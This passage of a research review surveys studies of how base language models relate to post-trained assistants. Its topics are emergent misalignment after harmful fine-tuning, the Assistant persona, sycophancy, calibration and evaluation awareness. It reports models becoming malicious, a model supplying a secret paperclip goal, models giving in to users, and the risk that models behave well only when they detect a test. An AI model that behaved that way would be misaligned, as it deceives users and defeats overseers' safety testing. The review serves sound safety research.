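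"Pre-existing" in Nadaf's title means that the structure existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf measured it only in a model that had already been post-trained, and says that whether it came from pretraining or post-training is an open question. The subspace overlaps substantially with the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how strongly a model is playing its default character, which is some reason to suspect post-training. Removing that overlap didn't change the deletion result, but this doesn't show where the rest of the structure came from. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on a base model the most valuable remaining measurement.

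### Can villains in ordinary text cause it?

If emergent misalignment brings back characters that a model learned in pretraining, then fine-tuning on the texts it learned them from might also cause emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

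They first repeated much of Wang and colleagues' analysis. Fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and for identifying as an assistant. Of the features they chose for steering, 20% could each cause misalignment alone. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

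The researchers then measured how active these features were on a million web documents from a public collection, because the models' own pretraining data are secret. The documents that activated the features most included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. This shows what kind of text activates the features, but not that such text created them.

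Finally, they fine-tuned the models on these documents. For each one, they wrote a matching user request and presented the lightly cleaned text as the assistant's answer. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers inspired by the same documents, and others inspired by random documents. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, with the percentage of incoherent answers in brackets, at the same learning rate. The first row used 5,400 examples from each of three domains, and the others used 1,000.

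| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice written by a model | 16.7–27.5 (7.1–15.4) | 25.4–35.0 (3.8–7.1) |
| Human-written documents | 2.3 (73.3) | 4.6 (32.1) |
| Model-written pairs based on those documents | 6.3 (16.3) | 10.4 (9.6) |
| Model-written pairs based on random documents | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The human-written texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while model-written answers on the same themes did to some extent. The themes mattered, because pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect. But content alone was not enough, so the format or phrasing of the answers must matter too.

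The human-written texts' failure is only weak evidence against characters inherited from pretraining. At this learning rate, a third to three-quarters of the models' answers were incoherent, and incoherent answers can't reveal a consistent malicious character. Gentler training kept the answers coherent in some runs but may have been too weak to change the model's character. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that model-written data do this more efficiently. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

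Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with human data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written datasets, some containing wrong answers or vulnerable code. Once they excluded models that had become too incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. These datasets also barely activated the toxic persona feature.

However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that human-written answers did cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen models on chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets made the models misaligned, and the downvoted answers did so more. Popular chemistry answers are unlikely to suggest a malicious author, so a bad author can't explain the whole effect. Some of it may be forgetting, in which fine-tuning weakens the safe behavior learned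 in post-training. The extra misalignment from the downvoted answers might reflect a worse author.

### Do misaligned models resemble their base models?

If forgetting fully explained the misalignment, a misaligned chat model should behave much like the base model it came from. Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question, in one of the few studies here that test a true base model's behaviour. The harmlessness scores of the base model and the misaligned models correlated at about 0.3 on average, both on 1,414 everyday questions and on 320 questions about harmful subjects.

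A correlation of 0.3 means that the base model's score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's score, so the fine-tuned models had not simply reverted to their base versions. The base model's activations on a question alone were more informative, predicting 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the misaligned model's answers would be. Activations from the chat model before the harmful fine-tuning did about as well.

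These results suggest that how a base model represents a question affects how badly a misaligned model will later answer it. They don't show that a represented character is responsible, since the predictor could rely on the question's topic or on how much freedom the question leaves for a harmful answer.

### Is it a change of character at all?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice and measured how evil their answers to 822 ordinary user prompts became. They also measured how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. They call the original model the "base model", but all six were instruct or chat models, so these measurements are not direct evidence about models at the end of pretraining.

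After harmful fine-tuning, models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before the fine-tuning. When the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. They argue that a model that had switched to an evil character should be evil on all prompts, and the fine-tuned models were not.

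Single answers are probably less predictable than the correlation suggests, because it uses the best layer for each model and scores averaged over bins of up to 20 prompts. In three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for evil answers. For insecure code, however, open-endedness could not explain the pattern.

Li and colleagues also found that the direction of misalignment depends on the training data. In an OLMo-3.1 chat model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Format seems to explain much of this, since the effect fell by about half on average when they rewrote advice as code,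 or code as advice, without changing the content.

This is good evidence against a single evil character that every harmful dataset activates, but weaker evidence against traits inherited from the base model. OLMo-3's base model has several quite different directions for evil, depending on the kind of text, so fine-tuning on insecure code and on bad medical advice could draw on different ones. Fine-tuning could also strengthen a trait mainly in situations like those in the training data, which would produce the observed pattern with distance from that data.

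Costa and Vicente (2026) propose another explanation in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, which is that harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters and tell them apart. Misalignment would then come partly from a reduced ability to portray characters, and not only from portraying a more malicious one.

They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. They compared each chat model with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code. Like Li and colleagues, they use "base" to mean the chat model before their own fine-tuning, so this study has no true base model either.

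GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A measure of how consistently the characters answered repeated questions also fell, by an average of 60% with secure code and 75% with insecure code.

So most of the loss of consistency comes from fine-tuning in general, but the extra loss with insecure code appeared in all four models. The models did not become measurably worse at a general knowledge test. The misaligned models also still rated care and fairness highly when they answered as themselves, whereas the original models gave both low ratings when they played toxic characters.

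The internal evidence is weaker. Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions and estimated how many dimensions its activations used to tell them apart. In the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code version than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure-code version. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two versions was only half a percentage point. Each version was also trained only once, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the result.

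Costa and Vicente acknowledge that collapse and inherited malice are compatible. A model could become both more likely to play a villain and worse at telling its characters apart. But collapse alone does not easily explain why steering with a single feature is enough to make an undamaged model malicious, or why a few dozen training steps on good data restore a misaligned one.

The evidence that base models represent these traits is therefore much more direct than the evidence that harmful fine-tuning uses them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured malice and sycophancy in true base models. Of the studies of what drives emergent misalignment, only Wang and colleagues' found the relevant features in a base model, and outside researchers cannot access that model. OLMo-3 would allow a more complete test. Researchers could extract evil vectors from its base model, fine-tune both the base model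 and the assistant on the same harmful advice, and measure whether the activations move along those vectors. They could then repeat the training with the vectors removed to see whether broad misalignment still appears. Adding texts about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data has not prevented emergent misalignment, as a later section explains, so it would help to know which inherited structure, if any, developers need to change.

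## Is the Assistant character inherited or built?

The Assistant, the character that answers a chatbot's users, seems to be partly inherited and partly built. Base models already represent the kinds of helpful people it resembles. Post-training makes it the default speaker, associates it with being an AI, and determines much of how it behaves under pressure.

### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, the best-known account of where the Assistant comes from, a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues set out this account in February 2026 and credit it largely to earlier writers.

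In the formal version, pretraining teaches the model a probability distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each post-training example, a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, then serves as evidence about which character $c$ is speaking:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c) \times P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a base model assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious, 9% to it being careless and 90% to it being competent. Suppose also that a malicious programmer would write a certain piece of insecure code 50% of the time, a careless one 5% of the time and a competent one 0.1% of the time. One training example with such code raises the probability of malice from 1% to 48%, and a second raises it to 92%.

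Post-training narrows the distribution of Assistant characters without fixing a single one, so the conversation can still shift which one the user meets. Marks and colleagues also accept that post-training teaches new skills, such as using the correct syntax to call software tools. Their central claim is that one can largely predict an AI system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

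### The behavioural evidence

If the Assistant is built from characters in the training text, it should sometimes resemble them in ways that no developer intended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon. Its reasoning seems to get worse when this happens, so training for good play probably didn't reward the panic.

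Fictional AIs also seem to contribute to the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in them. Because the prompt presupposed a secret goal, the result shows what source the model draws on when prompted for one, but doesn't show that it already had one.

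Marks and colleagues also published their essay on the online forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite of most of this evidence just as well. For example, most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could also have explained models staying well behaved after fine-tuning on such code. One of the essay's authors replied that the code in those experiments looks deliberately bad, and the reader disagreed.

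In the toy example, if careless programmers are as likely as malicious ones to write the code, the probability of malice never exceeds 10%, however many examples the model sees. The theory can therefore make a firm prediction in advance only if we know how the base model interprets the training data, and researchers rarely measure that.

### A direction for being the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant among the other characters that chat models can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from accountant to ghost. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five role descriptions, for 1,200 answers per role. A second model discarded answers that did not fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

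The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the first component had fantastical or theatrical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and professional ones such as analysts and reviewers at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, lay very close to the professional end of this component but nearer the middle of the other leading components.

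The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction, calculated by subtracting the average activation for all the roles from the average for ordinary answers. Pushing the models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was normally that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push its answer was that it was born in São Paulo.

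All of this concerns finished chat models, in which post-training could have created the axis, so Lu and colleagues ran two tests on base models.

### Do base models have the same axis?

In the first test, Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 27B base model on the answers that the chat version had written in each role, then repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99. The researchers conclude that the main differences between characters are probably already represented before post-training.

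This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both models processed the same text. A ghost's answers and an analyst's differ in vocabulary, tone and layout, and any good text predictor will represent those differences. The test shows that a base model can tell the characters apart in text written by a chat model, but not that it would write an Assistant like that itself. Comparing the components with those from a simple measure of word use would show how much of the match comes from wording.

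The cosines above 0.99 are especially hard to interpret. Average activations over long texts tend to share a large common part, whoever is speaking. Suppose this part has length 10 and the part specific to each role has length 1. Two roles whose specific parts are perpendicular would then have a cosine of

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

even though they have nothing distinctive in common. The components do not have this problem, because the researchers subtracted the average over all roles before computing them.

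The second test is more informative because the base models wrote the text. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the matching base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength.

When pushed towards the Assistant end, the base models described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and people with a religious or spiritual purpose much less often. They also used words like "friendly" and "helpful" more often. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

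Marks and colleagues call the findings on the Assistant Axis direct evidence that post-training selects a region of an existing space of characters. But the steering test measured backward transfer. It showed that steering a base model with the chat model's direction can make it describe a helpful person. Backward transfer also succeeded for refusal in models where forward transfer largely failed, so it doesn't establish that the chat model inherited the direction. That would require a forward-transfer test based on text the base model had written. The character traits in the previous section passed such a test in OLMo-3, so the Assistant Axis might too.

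The steered base models described human helpers, whereas an unsteered chat model usually says that it is an AI. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis becomes associated with being an AI during post-training. This may depend on when a base model was trained. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that only recent models were trained on text about earlier chatbots.

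A base model can represent the Assistant's traits without showing them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added descriptions of a well-behaved AI character throughout pretraining. At the end of pretraining, its model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

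### Base models cast as assistants

Researchers can also have a base model play the assistant in a conversation with a user and see how it behaves. Sycophancy is a useful test because many researchers attribute it to post-training, in which people or reward models favour agreeable answers, but others have found it in base models.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the two camps measured different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of models with seven or eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In one setting, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and in the other, the user objected after the model answered.

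Counting changed answers can mislead, because some models start out more certain than others. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the model's lead, which is how far it prefers its own answer to the suggested one, and the push, which is how much of that lead the claim removes:

$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

Suppose a base model assigns 60% probability to its own answer and 20% to a suggested one. The natural log of the ratio between them is 1.1. For a post-trained model that assigns 98% and 0.5%, it is 5.3. A claim that lowers both log ratios by 2 influences the models equally but changes only the base model's answer.

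Every base model gave some weight to claims in the prompt, and more to some sources than to others. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two claims, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is usually wrong, the base and finished models agreed on which had the larger push on the answer. Mentioning an option without endorsing it, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so much of the effect was not deference. In base models, the endorsement added only about one unit of push beyond the mention, multiplying the odds of the suggested answer by 2.7. Post-training raised this to between two and four units in three families and left it roughly unchanged in the Llama models.

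The results for objections were very different. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers and almost never abandoned their most certain ones. Every post-trained model abandoned its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Finished models typically abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training installs this behaviour.

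That conclusion may be too general. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages and found that most already gave in to users before post-training. In the test, the user describes an action, such as baking peanuts into biscuits for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

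Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models had chosen themselves, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts that a model might never have chosen. With only two possible verdicts, a model can infer which one the user prefers even from a bare objection. Naming an alternative also made a difference in Yao and colleagues' study, where the Llama base model switched to the user's suggestion about half the time, regardless of its initial confidence.

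Huang and Cai's results also show that the answer depends heavily on what counts as a base model. Before instruction data entered OLMo-3 7B's training in midtraining, user disagreement raised the probability that the model would abandon a verdict by 0.24. Within 2,000 steps of that data entering, it raised the probability by 0.59. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until SFT, which increased it from 0.10 to 0.27. So models may learn to abandon their verdicts less from ordinary web text than from examples of assistants.

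Post-training also changes which questions a model gives in on, and the average does not show this. Huang and Cai tested whether an earlier checkpoint could predict which questions the finished model would give in on, beyond what that model's answers without pressure already revealed. On a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction, base models scored at most 0.15 for six finished models. The same models' DPO checkpoints scored 0.85 to 0.98 when the user stated an opposing opinion. Models that shared a base but had different post-training gave in on different questions.

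Five versions of OLMo-3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning were an exception. Their base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94, which suggests that SFT and DPO cause much of the change. The persona selection model is consistent with all of this, since different post-training could select different assistants from the same base. But it did not predict which questions each assistant would give in on, and an auditor could not have identified those questions by testing the base model.

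### A prediction made in advance

A stricter test of the theory is whether a base model can predict what an unfamiliar kind of assistant would write. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told the OLMo-3 7B chat model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest because it had no opportunity to do so. The model then answered questions about everyday dilemmas, such as receiving too much change in a shop. Amram removed every answer that seemed harmful or unusual.

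The base model then scored each remaining answer twice, once after a description of an assistant with the secret desire and once after a neutral description. If the answer was more probable after the first description, that counted as evidence of the hidden instruction. A single answer often gives little evidence, so Amram added up the evidence from 30 answers. For comparison, Amram showed the same answers to the chat model that had written them and to GPT-4.1, and asked which instruction had produced them. The table gives the AUROC for several pairs of hidden instructions.

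| Hidden instructions compared | Material | Base model | Better of the two chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no instruction | Answers | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | Answers | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Love of owls or love of trains | Lists of numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Love of owls or love of eagles | Lists of numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | Lists of numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |

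The second row is the most convincing because both of its instructions include the words "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" and differ only in the secret desire. In the first row, only one instruction includes those words, so the base model might just detect the effect of being told to act that way.

These results are good evidence that a description of a character affects a base model and its chat version in similar ways, as the persona selection model predicts. They do not show that the ordinary Assistant came from pretraining, because a prompt created the hidden characters and the base model had already been trained on instruction data.

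### Does refusal depend on the character?

If post-training teaches the model to play a character who declines harmful requests, refusals should become rarer when the model plays a different character. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that a Llama and a Qwen chat model both refused far fewer harmful requests when a compliant character was active. The models still seemed to form the internal signal for refusal, but it had much less effect on what they wrote.

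Finding an intact refusal signal with a probe is therefore not enough to show that a model will refuse. The result also fits the behaviour of the Pythia base model, which refused far more often when its prompt described a polite assistant.

Dropping the Assistant character is not the same as becoming compliant, though. Zhong and Li found that the directions for compliance and refusal were both nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues found that models further from the Assistant end gave harmful answers more often, but the role also mattered. Models gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant. Keeping activations within the Assistant's usual range also reduced harmful answers, as a later section discusses. Neither team tested refusal in base models, so we don't know whether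 refusal's dependence on character predates post-training.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if the Assistant is a character, it may not explain everything a finished model does. Marks and colleagues leave open whether an AI system has goals or preferences that don't belong to any character, and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. People often picture this agent as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft, wearing a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the characters in the simulation have goals.

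An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character the model plays. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play someone who lies about them, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though the character isn't lying, so examining the Assistant's honesty would not reveal the problem.

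One experiment on this question compares the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. In the prompt, a user says that a coin toss will decide between two tasks, one that Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. The user's message stops just before the result, and the model continues it. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Sonnet 4.5 showed the same tendency across 50 versions of the prompt, while the base model typically gave each result about 50%.

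Here the model was writing the user's words, so post-training had changed more than how the Assistant speaks. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. The second explanation is compatible with the operating-system view. Other behaviour counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file, much as a base model would.

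The answer may change as developers do more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to create more opportunity for goals that belong to no character, although they did not find their model becoming less useful during 2025. Another reader of their essay instead expects the Assistant to change, as training for success at long tasks gradually distorts what it means by words like "honest". The Assistant would then still be in control, but pretraining text would be a poor guide to its behavior.

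## Does a base model know what it knows, and can it tell a test from ordinary use?

A base model's confidence usually matches how often it is right, and post-training often weakens that match. Base models also have features that indicate whether they can recall facts about a name, and at least some chat models rely on these features when they decline to answer. It is less clear whether base models can tell a test from ordinary use, because the two usually differ in their text, and a model could separate them by surface cues alone.

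### Confidence before post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 200 quiz answers with 70% confidence in each. If it is calibrated, about 140 of them will be right. If only 120 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration doesn't require knowledge, since a model that assigns 25% to each of four options and is right a quarter of the time is perfectly calibrated.

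The classic findings come from models that are now several generations old. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In 2023, OpenAI reported the same for the GPT-4 base model and found that post-training made its calibration worse.

A model's confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer is one token. In a free-form answer, a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris" or "It's Paris", so no single token's probability gives its confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and used a second model to group those with the same meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

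The tests covered models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Instruct models were not reliably calibrated in any of these styles.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by what pretraining rewards. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives 70% to an answer that is right only 60% of the time. Its average prediction error is

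$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the error to 0.673. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement if the model can roughly estimate, before it writes the first word, which answer it will give. A model that has to reason its way to an answer often can't do this, which would explain the exception. The researchers prove only part of this account, but its predictions held in their experiments.

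Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, by contrast, favours certainty even where the evidence is mixed. In the same example, a model that gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while a model that always gives the likelier answer is right in 60%.

### Confidence after post-training

An experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this explanation. The paper compared training methods using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same data. SFT, which uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. But the model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how these methods affect a base model.

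*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) starts from a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and follows it through the Tulu 3 recipe of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The final rate of confident errors was 3.83%, 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% above the rate after DPO. These ratios imply rates of about 0.28% for the base model and 2.8% after DPO, so most of the increase came before reinforcement learning. The rate of confident errors doesn't measure calibration, though, because a model that becomes more confident about everything will give more confident right answers as well as more confident wrong ones.

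For models that reason before answering, the result also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it started reasoning, but that its confidence after reasoning was more useful for picking out reliable solutions than the other methods compared. Post-training therefore doesn't simply destroy a model's ability to estimate its own accuracy.

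### Entropy neurons do not explain the change

Du and colleagues tested entropy neurons, found in a model's last layer, as a possible cause of the change in confidence. These neurons scale all the tokens' scores by the same factor, which changes the model's confidence but has little effect on which token is most likely. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both scores lowers this to 73%, but the first token is still more likely.

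To find these neurons, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and kept the ten whose direct effect varied least from token to token. They made five comparisons between base and post-trained models, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each comparison, the two models shared eight to ten of the ten neurons, and the measured properties of the shared neurons had barely changed.

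Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they compared the neurons' weights and not their activity. Earlier layers could activate the same neurons more or less strongly after post-training. Recording the neurons' activity on the same questions in both models would test this.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

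A model may be well calibrated on average without an internal sign that it lacks facts about a particular person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

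They then searched sparse autoencoders trained on the base models for features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The feature for unknown names was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

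These features seem to control whether the model looks up facts. Certain parts of the network, called attention heads, fetch facts about a name and carry them to where the model writes its answer. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous. Adding the known-name feature made them attend to it more.

Gemma 2's developers trained the chat version to decline some questions it lacks the information to answer. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 questions about unknown names to test whether it uses the base model's features to do this. Adding the unknown-name feature to the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced how often it declined and led it to invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

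The added pushes were about twice as long as a typical activation, so they may simply have disrupted the model. Removing the unknown-name direction from the chat model's weights avoids this problem, and it made the model decline far less often.

This is one of the strongest cases of post-training reusing an existing mechanism. Post-training seems to have connected the feature, which signals that no facts were found for a name, to a new response. In the base model, the feature plausibly already helps control the retrieval of facts. It also passes the forward-transfer test that the base model's refusal direction for harmful requests largely failed. The deletion result suggests that the chat model depends on the feature for a behaviour its developers taught it later.

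The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, so larger models may use more features for this. The features mark whether the model recognises a name, which is narrower than knowing whether it can answer a question. When asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little. So a model can use a signal about its own knowledge without being able to report it accurately.

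Ferrando and colleagues found a more general sign of uncertainty in a chat model, a feature that is active on web text in phrases such as "remains under investigation". It predicted the model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Because they found it with an autoencoder trained on the chat model, the feature may or may not come from pretraining.

### Can a base model tell that it is in a test?

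Safety tests are useful only if models behave the same way in ordinary use. A model that can tell the two apart might behave well only when it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tracked this ability, known as evaluation awareness, through the training of OLMo-3 7B and 32B.

They built a difference-of-means probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing. For example, one prompt in a pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They tested the probe on 100 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. MASK prompts pressure the model to say something false, for instance while playing a company's spokesperson.

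At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 in all six finished models tested, including the two OLMo-3 models. Probes built on the OLMo-3 base models also separated the two kinds of prompt. SFT improved the separation considerably, and later training left it roughly stable.

The directions changed in a similar way. The base model's direction was about 44 degrees from the directions at later training stages in the 7B model (cosine 0.72) and about 34 degrees from them in the 32B model (cosine 0.83). The directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final Think reasoning model had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Nearly all of the change therefore happened during SFT, though it may be part of a general shift in activations, as with OLMo-3's moral subspace.

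### Does the probe detect tests or their format?

Benchmark questions have a recognisable style, and a probe meant to detect testing could be detecting only that style. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, demonstrated this problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on benchmark questions and real chats seemed to tell them apart almost perfectly. But when Devbunova had a model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

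Devbunova then trained a second probe on data in which both tests and ordinary requests came in both formats. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests, which suggests that the model represents something about tests besides their format. However, the examples used to train and score the probe came from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources.

This objection applies less to how Heidari and colleagues built their probe, because they used matched prompts instead of benchmark questions. It applies fully to how they tested the probe, because MASK prompts and real chats differ in topic, length and style, and even a direction that only partly tracks style could separate them.

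Some of their other results suggest that the direction is an unreliable signal. The AUROC of 0.7 is from the best of many layers. At several layers, especially in the OLMo models, it fell below 0.5, which means the probe tended to rank real chats as more test-like than the benchmark prompts. In Nemotron3-49B, averaging over all the tokens in a prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and later layers. A cut-off that the researchers had set using two other benchmarks pointed the wrong way on MASK, but a direction that represented tests in general should put all benchmarks on the same side. Random directions stayed near 0.5, though, so the probe does detect some difference between benchmark prompts and real chats.

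Format also explains much of models' ability to recognize tests when researchers ask them directly. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models, including base models, judge whether transcripts came from tests. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17, with the largest gains in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

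When they used Devbunova's prompts to separate format from purpose, the scores of the instruct versions of those two models fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and from 0.644 to 0.491, which is about chance. Instruction tuning seems to have mostly improved these models' ability to recognise, or act on, the format of a benchmark. A detector can also respond to which model wrote a transcript, a further confound that *EvalDetectBench* (2026) identifies in such tests.

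Nayan and colleagues' internal evidence is more favourable. They reworded a set of questions so that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at spotting tests fell from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Rewording doesn't change a question's subject, though, so the probe could be relying on that. Running Devbunova's four-way comparison on OLMo-3's base model, with new sources in the test set, would better show whether the distinction predates post-training.

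### Models rarely mention being in a test

Heidari and colleagues also measured how often OLMo-3 mentions being in a test. At each stage, the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated them. The table gives the percentage of answers with a weak or ambiguous hint of a test, and the percentage in which the model explicitly recognised a test or adapted to one.

| Stage | 7B, weak hint | 7B, explicit | 32B, weak hint | 32B, explicit |
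|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
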